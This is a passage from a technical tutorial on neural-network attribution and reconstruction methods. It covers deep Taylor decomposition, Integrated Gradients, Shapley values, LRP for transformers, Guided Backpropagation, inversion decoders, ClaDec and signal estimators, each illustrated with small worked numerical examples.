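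This expansion is hard to apply to a whole network because searching for a nearby root point takes a lot of computation. It also leaves out higher-order terms, which can account for most of the score. For example, the score x₁x₂ is 6 at (2, 3), but both slopes are zero at the root point (0, 0), so expanding there assigns none of the score to either feature.

Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by expanding each neuron separately. An active ReLU neuron is linear in its inputs, so it has no higher-order terms, and its root points are easy to find. Neuron h₂ in the example has the sum x₂ − x₁, which is zero wherever the two features are equal. At the input (1, 2), its output of 1 divides as follows:

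| Root point | x₁ | x₂ | Corresponding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | 2 | Basic |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | Positive-only |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Squared weights |

The root point (0, 0) removes the whole input. Lowering only the feature with a positive weight until the neuron switches off gives the root point (1, 1). The root point nearest to the input is (1.5, 1.5), and it leads to a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. The sign of x₁'s relevance depends on the root point, because x₁ is higher than at (0, 0), which reduces the neuron's activation, but lower than at (1.5, 1.5), which increases it.

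Montavon and colleagues choose a root point based on the values that a layer's inputs can take. If the inputs can take any value, the nearest root point is suitable. ReLU outputs are never negative, which leads to the positive-only rule. Pixels have a minimum and a maximum value, so the first layer has a separate rule. These limits can still leave more than one possible root point, since (0, 0) is also a possible ReLU output. Kindermans and colleagues later learned root points from data.

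Montavon and colleagues also require every relevance to be positive or zero, so that a map is blank when the score is zero. This requirement conflicts with the signed relevance that Samek and colleagues want. It assumes that no pixel is evidence against the class, which is reasonable for a network that detects an object but not for one that combines evidence for and against the class.

To test the method, they trained a network with 400 hidden neurons to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Its output was meant to be 100 when a digit from 0 to 3 was present and 0 otherwise. With deep Taylor decomposition, the relevances added up to the output. When the whole network was expanded around a nearby root point instead, their sum differed from the output by 24.5 on average. Sensitivity maps marked parts of the image border, which carried no information.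 All methods placed most of the relevance on the correct digit. However, they had designed the network to suit the theory, with a single hidden layer and no positive offsets.

For deeper networks, the derivation also assumes that a hidden neuron's relevance is roughly its output times a constant. Samek and colleagues argue that this factor changes little because it averages over many neurons, which is a plausible argument but not a proof. The derivation covers the αβ rule only for α = 1 and β = 0. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives the general αβ rule by instead treating the backward pass as a game in which two players trace paths from the output to the input. The turn passes to the other player at each negative weight. The gradient follows from a related game. These proofs establish precisely what each rule computes, but they don't show that one division is better than another.

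### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, doesn't need rules for individual layers. It multiplies the change in each feature by the feature's average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Here t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The small changes in the score along the line add up to the total change, so the relevances sum to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, software computes the gradient at a limited number of points on the line and averages the results.

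The saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a gradient of 0 at x = 2. Between the baseline 0 and 2, its slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½ and the relevance is 2 × ½ = 1. This equals the full rise in the score, which the plain gradient does not reflect and SmoothGrad captures only in small part.

In the network with h₁ and h₂, Integrated Gradients with the baseline (0, 0) gives (2, 0), the same as the basic rule. Both neurons are active along the whole line from the baseline to the input, so the slopes never change.

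The straight line is only one possible path, and we could instead change one feature at a time. If we first raise x₁ from 0 to 1, the score rises to 1. Raising x₂ to 2 then brings it to 2, so each feature receives 1. In the other order, raising x₂ to 2 leaves the score at 0 and raising x₁ then adds 2, so x₁ receives 2 and x₂ receives 0. Both paths have the same endpoints and satisfy completeness, but only the first assigns any of the score to x₂.

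### Shapley values

Shapley values remove the dependence on the order by averaging over all orders. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's joint profit among its members. For a classifier, v(S) is the score when only the features in the set S are present. A feature's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain feature i. The difference in brackets is how much the score changes when i is added to S, and the factor before it is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the network above, averaging over the two orders gives (1.5, 0.5).

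The function max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) was a problem for occlusion. With a baseline of zero, whichever feature is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature is first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½. Integrated Gradients is not well defined here, because the two features are equal all along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the maximum has no gradient where they are equal. The result therefore depends on how the software handles ties.

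For min(x₁, x₂), only the feature that is added second raises the score, and each again receives ½. Shapley values therefore can't distinguish two features that can replace each other from two that are both necessary. Occlusion can distinguish them, but only because its values don't have to satisfy completeness.

Shapley values also depend on how absent features are handled. One option replaces them with random values from the dataset, regardless of the features that are present. Another averages the score only over inputs that match the present features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two are equivalent only if the features are independent. For the linear model x₁ − x₂ at (3, 2), using the four-input dataset, the first option gives Shapley values of (2.5, −1.5). Under the second, knowing x₁ = 3 fixes the score at 1, while knowing only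 x₂ = 2 leaves an average score of 0, so the Shapley values are (1, 0) and the suppressor x₂ gets no credit.

That result depends on the whole score being predictable from x₁ alone. If knowing x₁ brought the expected score only to 0.6, the values would be (0.8, 0.2). The suppressor would then receive 0.2 for helping to interpret x₁, even though it has no link to the class.

### What the baseline decides

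Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the average input, random training examples and blurred images as common baselines. A linear model shows how much depends on this choice, because Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline both reduce to wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). For the model x₁ − x₂ at (3, 2), four baselines give four different answers:

| Baseline | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), all zeros | 3 | −2 |
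| (0.5, 0.5), dataset average | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| (2, 2), same noise without the class signal | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 3), noise raised to match x₁ | 0 | 1 |

The baselines all have a score of 0 and the relevances always add up to 1, so neither the model nor completeness determines which baseline to use. The baseline (2, 2) recovers the signal, but finding it required knowing how the data arose. It is the distractor from the earlier split of (3, 2), while (3, 3) is the distractor from the other split, which we couldn't rule out from the model alone.

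Neither method assigns relevance to a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero relevance even if the classifier recognises the object by its dark colour. In the network with h₁ and h₂, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the Integrated Gradients result from (2, 0) to (0, 1). The relevances then sum to 1 instead of 2 because the score at the new baseline is already 1. Each result is correct for its own baseline, so a relevance map is incomplete unless the baseline is reported with it.

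LRP has no explicit baseline, but the root points play a similar role within each neuron. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method of this kind makes some such assumption, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting it. The checklist makes maps easier to interpret, but researchers still have to decide which comparison suits their purpose.

### Relevance in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models and many image classifiers, contain operations that the original LRP rules don't cover. A transformer splits the input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each token by lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the network multiplies its query by the keys of all tokens and applies a softmax to the products, which gives attention weights that add up to 1. The output is the sum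 of the values, each multiplied by its attention weight.

When a network multiplies two numbers, it is hard to decide how to split the product's relevance between them. This problem already arose in older networks for text, in which a gate between 0 and 1 scales a signal. Suppose a gate of 0.5 scales a signal of 4, and the product has a relevance of 2. Researchers have proposed giving all of the relevance to the signal, giving 1 to each, or dividing it in proportion to size, which gives the gate 0.22 and the signal 1.78. Samek and colleagues report that giving it all to the signal clearly performed best for standard networks of this type.

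In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), Chefer, Gur and Wolf propagated relevance through the attention layers of transformers with a method based on deep Taylor decomposition. Ali and colleagues (2022) proposed conservative propagation, which treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the values. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied LRP rules only in the attention blocks and left out the ordinary layers between them.

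Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, objected that freezing the attention weights leaves part of the network unexplained. Their method splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors and continues through the softmax to the queries and keys. If sᵢ is the softmax output for input zᵢ, the rule is

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ × (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ Σⱼ R(sⱼ))

If two tokens have attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 4 and 0, the output is 3. We give this output a relevance of 3. Conservative propagation assigns all of it to the first token's value, while AttnLRP assigns 1.5 to that value and 1.5 to its attention weight. If the weights come from query–key products of 1.1 and 0, AttnLRP then passes 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5), or about 0.41, to the first product and nothing to the second. The remaining 1.09 of the attention weight's relevance is lost.

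Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss. A softmax over N zeros returns 1/N for each, so in their view part of its output doesn't come from its inputs, and a constant offset should absorb that part. They report more faithful maps than competing methods on several language models and vision transformers. But under their rule, adding 1 to both query–key products changes the products' relevances to about 0.79 and −0.38, even though the attention weights stay the same.

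*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with the equal split. For example, the product 2 × 3 × 4 is 24. If a network first multiplies 2 by 3, the equal split gives the factors relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they are 12, 6 and 6. Both orders compute the same function, so the difference comes only from how the program is written. Experiments in the paper confirmed the effect in small image networks with a simplified attention layer, where both groupings are possible.

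They also compared conservative propagation and AttnLRP with leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to one token at a time, on the language model BERT and two sets of film reviews. Conservative propagation matched leave-one-out better, mainly because it skips the softmax in the middle and later layers. AttnLRP does better in tests that insert or delete many tokens in order of relevance. Leave-one-out is a debatable standard, since it misses features that can replace each other. The comparison shows that the two methods approximate different things, but it doesn't establish which is more faithful.

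Later work extends both approaches. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, observed that existing rules left out the positional encoding, the part of the network's input that gives each token's position. Its relevance was lost, which violated completeness, so they wrote rules to recover it. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches LRP rules to the individual operations that software records for computing gradients, aiming to make LRP work for any architecture. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses the AttnLRP rules to compute the relevance of tokens while a model is running.

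Researchers still disagree about whether to hold attention weights fixed. *Playing the Network Backward* returns to holding them fixed in vision transformers. In its tests, sending ordinary gradients through the attention block instead lowered a measure of how well the maps located objects from 0.711 to 0.624. But even when a map made with fixed weights locates the object well, it explains only what the network did with the tokens it attended to, not why it attended to them.

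### The Normalized Relevance Measure

The relevance of an input feature adds up everything that reached it through the network, so opposite effects can cancel out of sight. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, start from single walks instead. A walk passes through one neuron in each layer, from an input feature to the output. Its relevance is the product of the shares that an LRP rule assigns at each step, scaled so that all walks together add up to 1. The network with h₁ and h₂ has four walks:

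| Walk | Basic rule | Positive-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ through h₁ | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| x₁ through h₂ | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₂ through h₁ | 1 | 0.67 |
| x₂ through h₂ | −1 | 0 |

Under the basic rule, x₂'s relevance of 0 is the sum of 1 through h₁ and −1 through h₂. Every other relevance is also a sum over walks. For example, the relevance of hidden neuron h₁ is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The calculation follows the laws of probability, except that values can be negative. One can also compute a conditional relevance, such as the fraction of h₁'s relevance that comes from x₁, which is one third.

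Xiong and colleagues show that several existing methods compute sums of this kind and differ in which walks they count. Standard LRP adds up all walks from each input feature to the chosen output. Concept relevance propagation, which explains the role of a chosen hidden neuron, keeps only the walks through that neuron. Other variants measure the relevance of a hidden neuron itself or of a group of connected nodes. The framework still needs a propagation rule to supply the shares, so it gives no reason to prefer one column of the table over the other. Xiong and colleagues only sketch how it might include gradient and occlusion methods.

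They tested whether the relevance of pairs of hidden neurons matches their joint effect, which they measured by removing the neurons separately and together. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.46 for the sum of the neurons' separate LRP relevances. For groups of three, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.01. The comparison somewhat favours the new measure, since adding up separate relevances was never meant to capture interactions.

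Another experiment shows why the scaling matters. Each input was a series of 100 steps in which only step 80 determined the class, and the network classified every series correctly. Scaled relevance was highest at step 80. Without scaling, the chosen rule passed on more relevance than it received at each step back in time, so the earliest steps received enormous values although they did not affect the class.

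## Reconstruction of the pattern the model responded to

A relevance map can attribute most of a "rooster" score to the bird's red comb without showing whether the model responded to the comb's colour, jagged outline or texture. A reconstruction should resolve this by showing the pattern itself, but researchers use the term "reconstruction" for three procedures that produce very different pictures.

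Back-projection sends one neuron's output, or activation, back through the network to the pixels. Inversion produces an image that would produce similar activations to those of a whole layer, which are the network's internal representation of the original image. Activation maximization builds an image that makes a chosen neuron's activation or a class score as high as possible. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) cites Erhan et al. (2009) as one of the earliest works on this method.

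Activation maximization doesn't use the input that the classifier labelled, so it can't explain a single prediction. For the linear model x₁ − x₂, the highest-scoring input of length 1 is (0.71, −0.71), whether the classifier labelled (3, 2) or (0, −1). This prototype of the class also points along the filter (1, −1), not the pattern (1, 0).

### Back-projection through a ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus introduced the best-known form of back-projection, DeconvNet, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). DeconvNet keeps one activation in a layer of a convolutional network, sets the layer's other activations to zero, and runs the network's operations in reverse. Max-pooling has no exact reverse because it keeps only the largest value in each small region, so DeconvNet records where each maximum was during the forward pass and puts the value back there. Simonyan and colleagues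 showed that these steps compute the gradient, except at the ReLUs.

Springenberg and colleagues found that DeconvNet gave no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of their network, which had no max-pooling. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), they proposed Guided Backpropagation, which again differs from the gradient only at the ReLUs. Suppose a ReLU received a sum of 2 or −2 in the forward pass, and a signal of 3 or −3 reaches it in the backward pass. The three methods pass on the following values:

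| Forward sum | Backward signal | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient blocks the signal where the neuron was inactive. DeconvNet blocks negative signals, whether or not the neuron was active. Guided Backpropagation blocks the signal if the neuron was inactive or the signal is negative, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes.

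In the previous section's network with the score h₁ − h₂, the gradient at (1, 2) is (2, 0). The backward signal is 1 at h₁ and −1 at h₂. DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation both drop the −1 and return (1, 1), the gradient of h₁ alone, so the explanation omits h₂ even though it lowers the score.

According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), in a deeper network a pixel stands out under Guided Backpropagation only if some path connects it to the output through active neurons and positive slopes at every layer. The map therefore shows features whose presence supports the output and omits those that count against it.

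A linear model has no ReLUs, so all three methods return its gradient. For x₁ − x₂, the gradient is the filter, so none of the methods reconstructs the pattern. PatternNet, a later method by Kindermans and colleagues, addresses this by replacing the weights with patterns estimated from data in the backward pass.

### Recovering the image whatever the class

Maps from DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation look much cleaner than gradient maps and show crisp outlines of the object. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that the outlines are crisp because the methods partly copy the input image, and that the copy has little to do with the classifier's decision.

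"A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations" analyzes a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer. All the weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, so the network has learned nothing. The paper proves that if the network has enough filters, Guided Backpropagation still returns approximately the input image for every class.

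A toy example with eight filters, pointing in evenly spaced directions around a circle, shows why. For an image patch (1, 2), the active filters are the four that point within 90 degrees of it: (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71), (0, 1) and (−0.71, 0.71). One class gives a weight of 1 to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and −1 to the other two, and a second class has the opposite weights. The gradients for the two classes are therefore exact opposites, (1, −0.41) and (−1, 0.41). Guided Backpropagation drops the negative weights and returns (1, 1) and (0, 1.41), which both point within 27 degrees of the patch. Every active filter has a positive component along the patch. With hundreds of random filters, these components add up while the perpendicular ones cancel, so the sum points along the patch for either class.

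DeconvNet also sums the filters of inactive neurons, which correlate negatively with the patch. In the random network it therefore produces noise, as the gradient does. Max-pooling changes this because it mostly selects positions where the neuron was active. Putting values back at those positions approximately restores the condition DeconvNet had dropped, that only active filters contribute. Nie and colleagues suggest that the odd textures in DeconvNet maps arise because the match is not exact.

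The number of filters needed depends on the size of the patch. For patches of 3 by 3 colour pixels, at most about a thousand filters are enough to keep the estimation error below 0.1. A fully connected layer, in which each neuron receives the whole image, needs far more neurons. In experiments, such a network with 70,000 hidden neurons gave a worse picture than a convolutional one with 64 filters, even though the images measured only 64 by 64 pixels.

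The proof doesn't cover trained networks, for which the argument is looser. Trained filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges barely activate them and drop out of the map. This would explain why the recovery is only partial. To explain why the class makes no difference, Nie and colleagues compared the weights of two neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, a trained image network. They found nearly identical histograms and inferred that all neurons in that layer send back nearly the same picture. But neurons with identical histograms can still have their large weights in different places.

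The experiments support the conclusion better than this step does. For each of 10,000 photographs, Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was much smaller for DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation than for the gradient. They also altered a photograph of a panda, too slightly for a person to notice, so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed. Finally, they gave some layers random weights, as later randomization tests do. The Guided Backpropagation map looked almost the same with random weights in the fully connected layers as with trained ones.

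These results are stronger evidence against DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation than for the gradient. The gradient maps for two classes were also far apart in a VGG-16 with random weights, which had learned no classes. A large distance therefore shows only that a map changes with the class, and the map may still mark the wrong pixels. Noisy gradients can also change when the image is altered slightly, even if the label stays the same. But a map that is nearly identical for every class can't explain why the model chose one class over the others. It still shows which details the convolutional layers let through, and Guided Grad-CAM uses these details by multiplying the map by a coarser one that does depend on the class.

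### Searching for an image that fits

Back-projection uses information from every layer it passes through, such as the recorded positions of the maxima, whereas inversion uses only the activations of one layer. According to *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014), back-projection shows how a network obtains an output, and inversion shows what information the output preserves.

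Their method searches for an image x whose representation Φ(x) is close to Φ₀, the representation of the original image. It minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x).

The first term measures the mismatch between the two representations. The second, the image prior, penalises pictures that don't look like photographs, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi used one penalty that keeps pixel values in a normal range and another, total variation, that discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The search starts from random noise and follows the gradient of the whole expression for a few hundred steps.

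The prior matters because many images can have the same representation. If the representation is the score of the linear model x₁ − x₂, and the score is 1, (3, 2), (0, −1) and (1, 0) all fit perfectly. A prior that penalizes x₁² + x₂² selects (0.5, −0.5). This point again lies along the filter, since neither the model nor the prior contains information about how the data vary.

Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 photographs from their representations at every layer of a network similar to AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked like slightly blurred photographs. Those from the fully connected layers showed parts of the object in new arrangements, such as several copies of a flamingo at different positions and sizes. The last layer was among the easiest to match, with an average error of 8.5%. This error is the distance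 between the representations of the reconstruction and the original, relative to the typical distance between those of different photographs. Because it compares representations rather than pixels, a picture can have a low error and look nothing like the original. With a prior a hundred times weaker, the error fell to 5.3%, but at such settings the pictures barely resembled natural images. The recognisable pictures therefore owe much of their appearance to the prior.

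### Decoding with a trained network

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with a second network, a decoder. They trained it on many photographs to predict each photograph from its representation with the smallest squared error. The best possible prediction under this measure is

E[x | Φ(x) = Φ₀],

the average of all natural images that have the representation Φ₀. Where those images agree, the picture is sharp, and where they differ, it is blurred.

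In the two-feature example, the decoder recovers the pattern that the search missed because it averages over real data. In the dataset of four inputs, (3, 2) and (0, −1) have a score of 1, and their average is (1.5, 0.5). The inputs with a score of −1 average to (−0.5, 0.5). Subtracting the dataset average of (0.5, 0.5) leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The result matches the pattern because the best linear prediction of the features from the output has the slope cov(x, y) / var(y), which is the formula for the pattern.

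A decoder is also much faster, taking about 5 milliseconds per image compared with a reported 6 seconds for the search. Applied to AlexNet, it recovered colours and the rough position of objects even from the last layer, where the pictures of Mahendran and Vedaldi had lost both. Dosovitskiy and Brox decoded only part of the last layer to find where this information was held. The five largest activations, which correspond to the five most probable classes, contributed little, and most of the detail came from the small values for all the other classes. This may explain why the search lost the colours, since an image can match the large activations well and still get the small ones wrong.

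However, a decoder can add details that the representation doesn't contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox also decoded HOG, a hand-designed description of the edge directions in each part of an image. They computed it from greyscale copies, so it contained no colour information. The decoder still coloured grass, sky and sea correctly because it had learned what such scenes usually look like, though it sometimes chose the wrong colour. The finished picture doesn't show which details came from the representation and which the decoder guessed.

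### ClaDec and its reference autoencoder

Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, deal with such errors by comparing two reconstructions. Their method, ClaDec, trains a decoder on one layer of a fixed classifier. They also train a reference autoencoder with the same architecture, but adjust both its encoder and decoder to reproduce the image. The explanation consists of the original image and the two reconstructions. They attribute the loss of a detail to the classifier if only ClaDec's reconstruction lacks it, but if both do, the decoder may be the cause.

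The classifier mistook a handwritten 9 for a 7. In the reconstructions from successive layers, the digit's loop gradually opened until the last one showed a 7. For photographs of handbags, the reference autoencoder reproduced grey tones that ClaDec lost. Neither reproduced fine texture, so its absence is not evidence about the classifier.

Schneider and Vlachos tested whether the reconstructions reflect the classifier by training new classifiers on the reconstructions alone. They used two architectures, VGG-11 and ResNet-10, and three collections of small images. The table gives some of the results for VGG-11 on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs in 100 classes.

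| Layer | Pixel error, ClaDec | Pixel error, reference | New classifier's accuracy, ClaDec | New classifier's accuracy, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth from last | 0.08 | 0.01 | 49% | 43% |
| Second from last | 0.11 | 0.06 | 41% | 37% |
| Last | 0.16 | 0.12 | 31% | 37% |

ClaDec's reconstructions were further from the original images than the reference autoencoder's, but those made from layers before the last were mostly easier to classify. Schneider and Vlachos conclude that the classifier's layers keep the information that matters for the class. Part of this advantage was to be expected, because the classifier had learned from the labels and the reference autoencoder had not. At the last layer, the reference autoencoder did better in four of the six combinations of architecture and dataset.

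Researchers can also make the decoder follow the classifier more closely by training it to produce reconstructions that the original classifier assigns to the correct class. In one test with VGG-11, using only this training goal raised the new classifier's accuracy from 88.2% to 90.3% but made the pictures unrecognisable. With a weight of 0.9 on this goal, the accuracy was 90.1% and the pixel error rose only from 7.5 to 8.4.

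In a user study, 59 people, most of them unfamiliar with neural networks, compared pictures of clothing with ClaDec's reconstructions. Schneider and Vlachos judged 98% of the 295 answers valid. Two thirds of the answers mentioned the overall shape, which people mostly described as preserved. The study shows that people can describe the differences between two pictures, but it didn't test whether they drew correct conclusions about the classifier.

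### Retained information and used information

A reconstruction can include information that did not influence the prediction. Suppose a layer computes x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂, and the score uses only the difference. For the input (3, 2), the activations are 1 and 5, and a decoder can recover both features exactly from them. The reconstruction then includes all the noise, although the sum, 5, has no effect on the score.

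Schneider and Vlachos found an example of this in a real network when they ran ClaDec on classifiers at different stages of training. Before training, the classifier labelled 10% of the images correctly, and ClaDec's reconstructions had a pixel error of 5.4. After 64 rounds of training, its accuracy was 90.4% and the pixel error was 6.1. The untrained classifier therefore retained more of the image than the trained one. A new classifier trained on the untrained one's reconstructions reached 85% accuracy, so they contained information about the class that the untrained classifier did not use. Random weights tend to preserve the distances between inputs, which gives a decoder enough information to reconstruct the images.

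A detail missing from the reconstruction may still have mattered to the prediction, although Schneider and Vlachos call omitted concepts irrelevant. In a network where each layer passes information only to the next, later layers can't use what an earlier layer has removed, but the network may have needed the detail in order to remove it. For example, the score x₁ − x₂ contains no noise because the model used x₂ to cancel it, so the picture decoded from the score shows only the average value of x₂. Similarly, if a classifier detects a watermark and corrects for it, the reconstruction could lack the watermark. A decoder trained with squared error may also miss a small detail that the layer does contain, because large areas contribute more to the error.

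Testing whether the classifier used some information requires changing that information and observing the prediction. Schneider and Vlachos did this by covering a square of each image with grey. They tried 16 positions and counted a square as relevant if covering it strongly changed the reconstruction. For the last layer of VGG-11 on CIFAR-100, the classifier's accuracy was 27.7% with the most relevant square covered and 39.9% with the least relevant one covered. For an early layer of ResNet-10, accuracy was slightly higher with the most relevant square covered (46.6%) than with the least relevant one covered (45.3%). Early layers retain almost everything, so the reconstruction changes most where grey differs most from the original pixels, which can be a plain white background. The test on the early layer therefore measured what the layer retained and gave little evidence of what the classifier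 used.

### The smallest part that preserves the response

*Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) combines inversion with a test of what the classifier uses. The method looks for a small part of the original image that produces the same response, rather than generating new pixels. A small network learns a mask of zeros and ones, which is multiplied by the image. The masked image should keep the classifier's top label, its probabilities and its activations at five layers. Further terms in the training objective favour small, compact masks and require the label to stay the same when random content fills the hidden area.

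The neurons of the network from the first section compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). At the input (3, 2), keeping only x₁ preserves the label but raises the first neuron's activation from 1 to 3. Only a mask that keeps both features leaves that activation at 1. Matching activations can therefore keep a suppressor, here x₂, that a method based only on the label would drop.

A ResNet-18 network still labelled one photograph as a dog when a mask kept only about 5% of the pixels, and another as an otter when it kept about 2%. When the network mistook a wooden toilet seat for a paint brush, the mask kept almost nothing but the decorative print on the seat. In another photograph of a dog, the mask included the leash, which Suhail and colleagues interpret as a learned shortcut.

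The dog's class had a higher probability in the masked image than in the original, which was attributed to the removal of irrelevant background. If so, the background was relevant, because it had been lowering the probability. Similarly, if the score is x₁ − x₂ and the input is (3, 2), setting x₂ to 0 raises the score from 1 to 3. The mask hides such evidence against the class. It also shows only one part of the input that is enough to preserve the response, even when there are others. If the score is max(x₁, x₂) and the input is (1, 1), either feature alone preserves the score, but a minimal mask keeps only one and doesn't show that the other would have worked equally well.

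The size of the mask also depends on the settings. The mask covered a small patch of a dog when the penalty on area was strong and the whole animal when it was weak. Suhail and colleagues present individual examples without measuring the method on a larger set of images or comparing it with others, so it remains unclear how often such small masks exist and how well the activations match.

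## Deriving all three answers from one estimate of the signal

So far, sensitivity, relevance and reconstruction have each needed a procedure of their own. Kindermans and colleagues propose to derive all three from a single estimate of the signal. Their argument has four premises:

1. Every input is the sum of a signal and a distractor, x = s + d.
2. The filter extracts the output from the signal and cancels the distractor, so w · s = y and w · d = 0, where y is the model's output.
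3. The relevance of a feature is its filter weight times its signal, wᵢsᵢ.
4. A network is a chain of neurons, and each neuron is a small linear model followed by a ReLU. One can therefore explain every neuron separately and link the explanations in a backward pass.

For the linear model x₁ − x₂ at (3, 2), the filter w = (1, −1) is the sensitivity and the signal s = (1, 0) is the reconstruction. Multiplying them feature by feature gives the relevance, (1, 0). The relevances add up to w · s, which equals the score by the second premise.

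The three answers are now consistent, but only because the definition of relevance has changed. Input times gradient gave x₂ a relevance of −2, whereas filter times signal gives it 0. Both satisfy completeness, but the first divides the score among the parts of the input and the second among the parts of the signal. Under the new definition, only the sensitivity still shows that the model depends on x₂.

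### Root points and signal estimators

In deep Taylor decomposition, a root point x̃ is an input at which the neuron's sum is zero, so w · x̃ = 0. The distractor must meet the same condition under the second premise, so choosing a root point means estimating the distractor. The difference x − x̃, which the method multiplies by the weights to divide the relevance, is then the estimate of the signal. Every propagation rule derived from a root point therefore relies on an assumption, perhaps unintended, about which part of the input is noise.

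Kindermans and colleagues write such an assumption as a signal estimator S(x), a function that takes an input and returns its estimated signal. The identity estimator treats the whole input as signal:

S(x) = x

This corresponds to the root point at zero and to the basic LRP rule. The filter-based estimator assumes that the signal lies along the filter, which is also the implicit assumption of DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation:

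S(x) = w (w · x) / (w · w)

The linear estimator replaces the filter with the pattern a = cov(x, y) / var(y):

S(x) = a (w · x)

At the input (3, 2), with the pattern (1, 0) from the dataset of four inputs, the three estimators give the following results.

| Estimator | Distractor (root point) | Signal | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (0, 0) | (3, 2) | (3, −2) |
| Filter-based | (2.5, 2.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
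| Linear | (2, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

All three estimates satisfy the second premise, as would infinitely many others, so choosing between them takes a further test that involves the data.

### A quality criterion for the signal

If an estimator has found the whole signal, whatever remains of the input should contain no information about the output. Kindermans and colleagues turn this idea into a measure of quality:

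ρ(S) = 1 − max over v of corr(w · x, v · (x − S(x)))

Here x − S(x) is the remainder, and v is a list of weights for combining its features. The formula uses the combination that correlates most strongly with the output. An estimator gets the best value of 1 when no linear combination of the remainder's features correlates with the output.

The linear estimator leaves remainders of (2, 2) and (−1, −1) for the positive inputs (3, 2) and (0, −1), and the same remainders for the negative inputs (1, 2) and (−2, −1). Their correlation with the output is therefore 0, and the quality is 1. The filter-based estimator leaves (2.5, 2.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) in the positive class, and (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −1.5) in the negative class. These remainders are larger on average in the positive class, so their correlation with the output is 0.32 and the quality is 0.68.

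The fourth estimator takes account of the ReLU. A neuron with a negative sum outputs zero however much noise the sum contains, so its filter only has to cancel the distractor for inputs that activate it. The noise may have a different structure in active and inactive cases. The two-component estimator therefore uses a separate pattern for each:

S(x) = a₊ (w · x) if w · x > 0, and a₋ (w · x) otherwise

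The pattern for the active case is

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x] E[y]) / (w · (E₊[xy] − E₊[x] E[y])),

where E₊ is the average over inputs with a positive sum and E is the average over all inputs. The formula for a₋ is the same with the remaining inputs.

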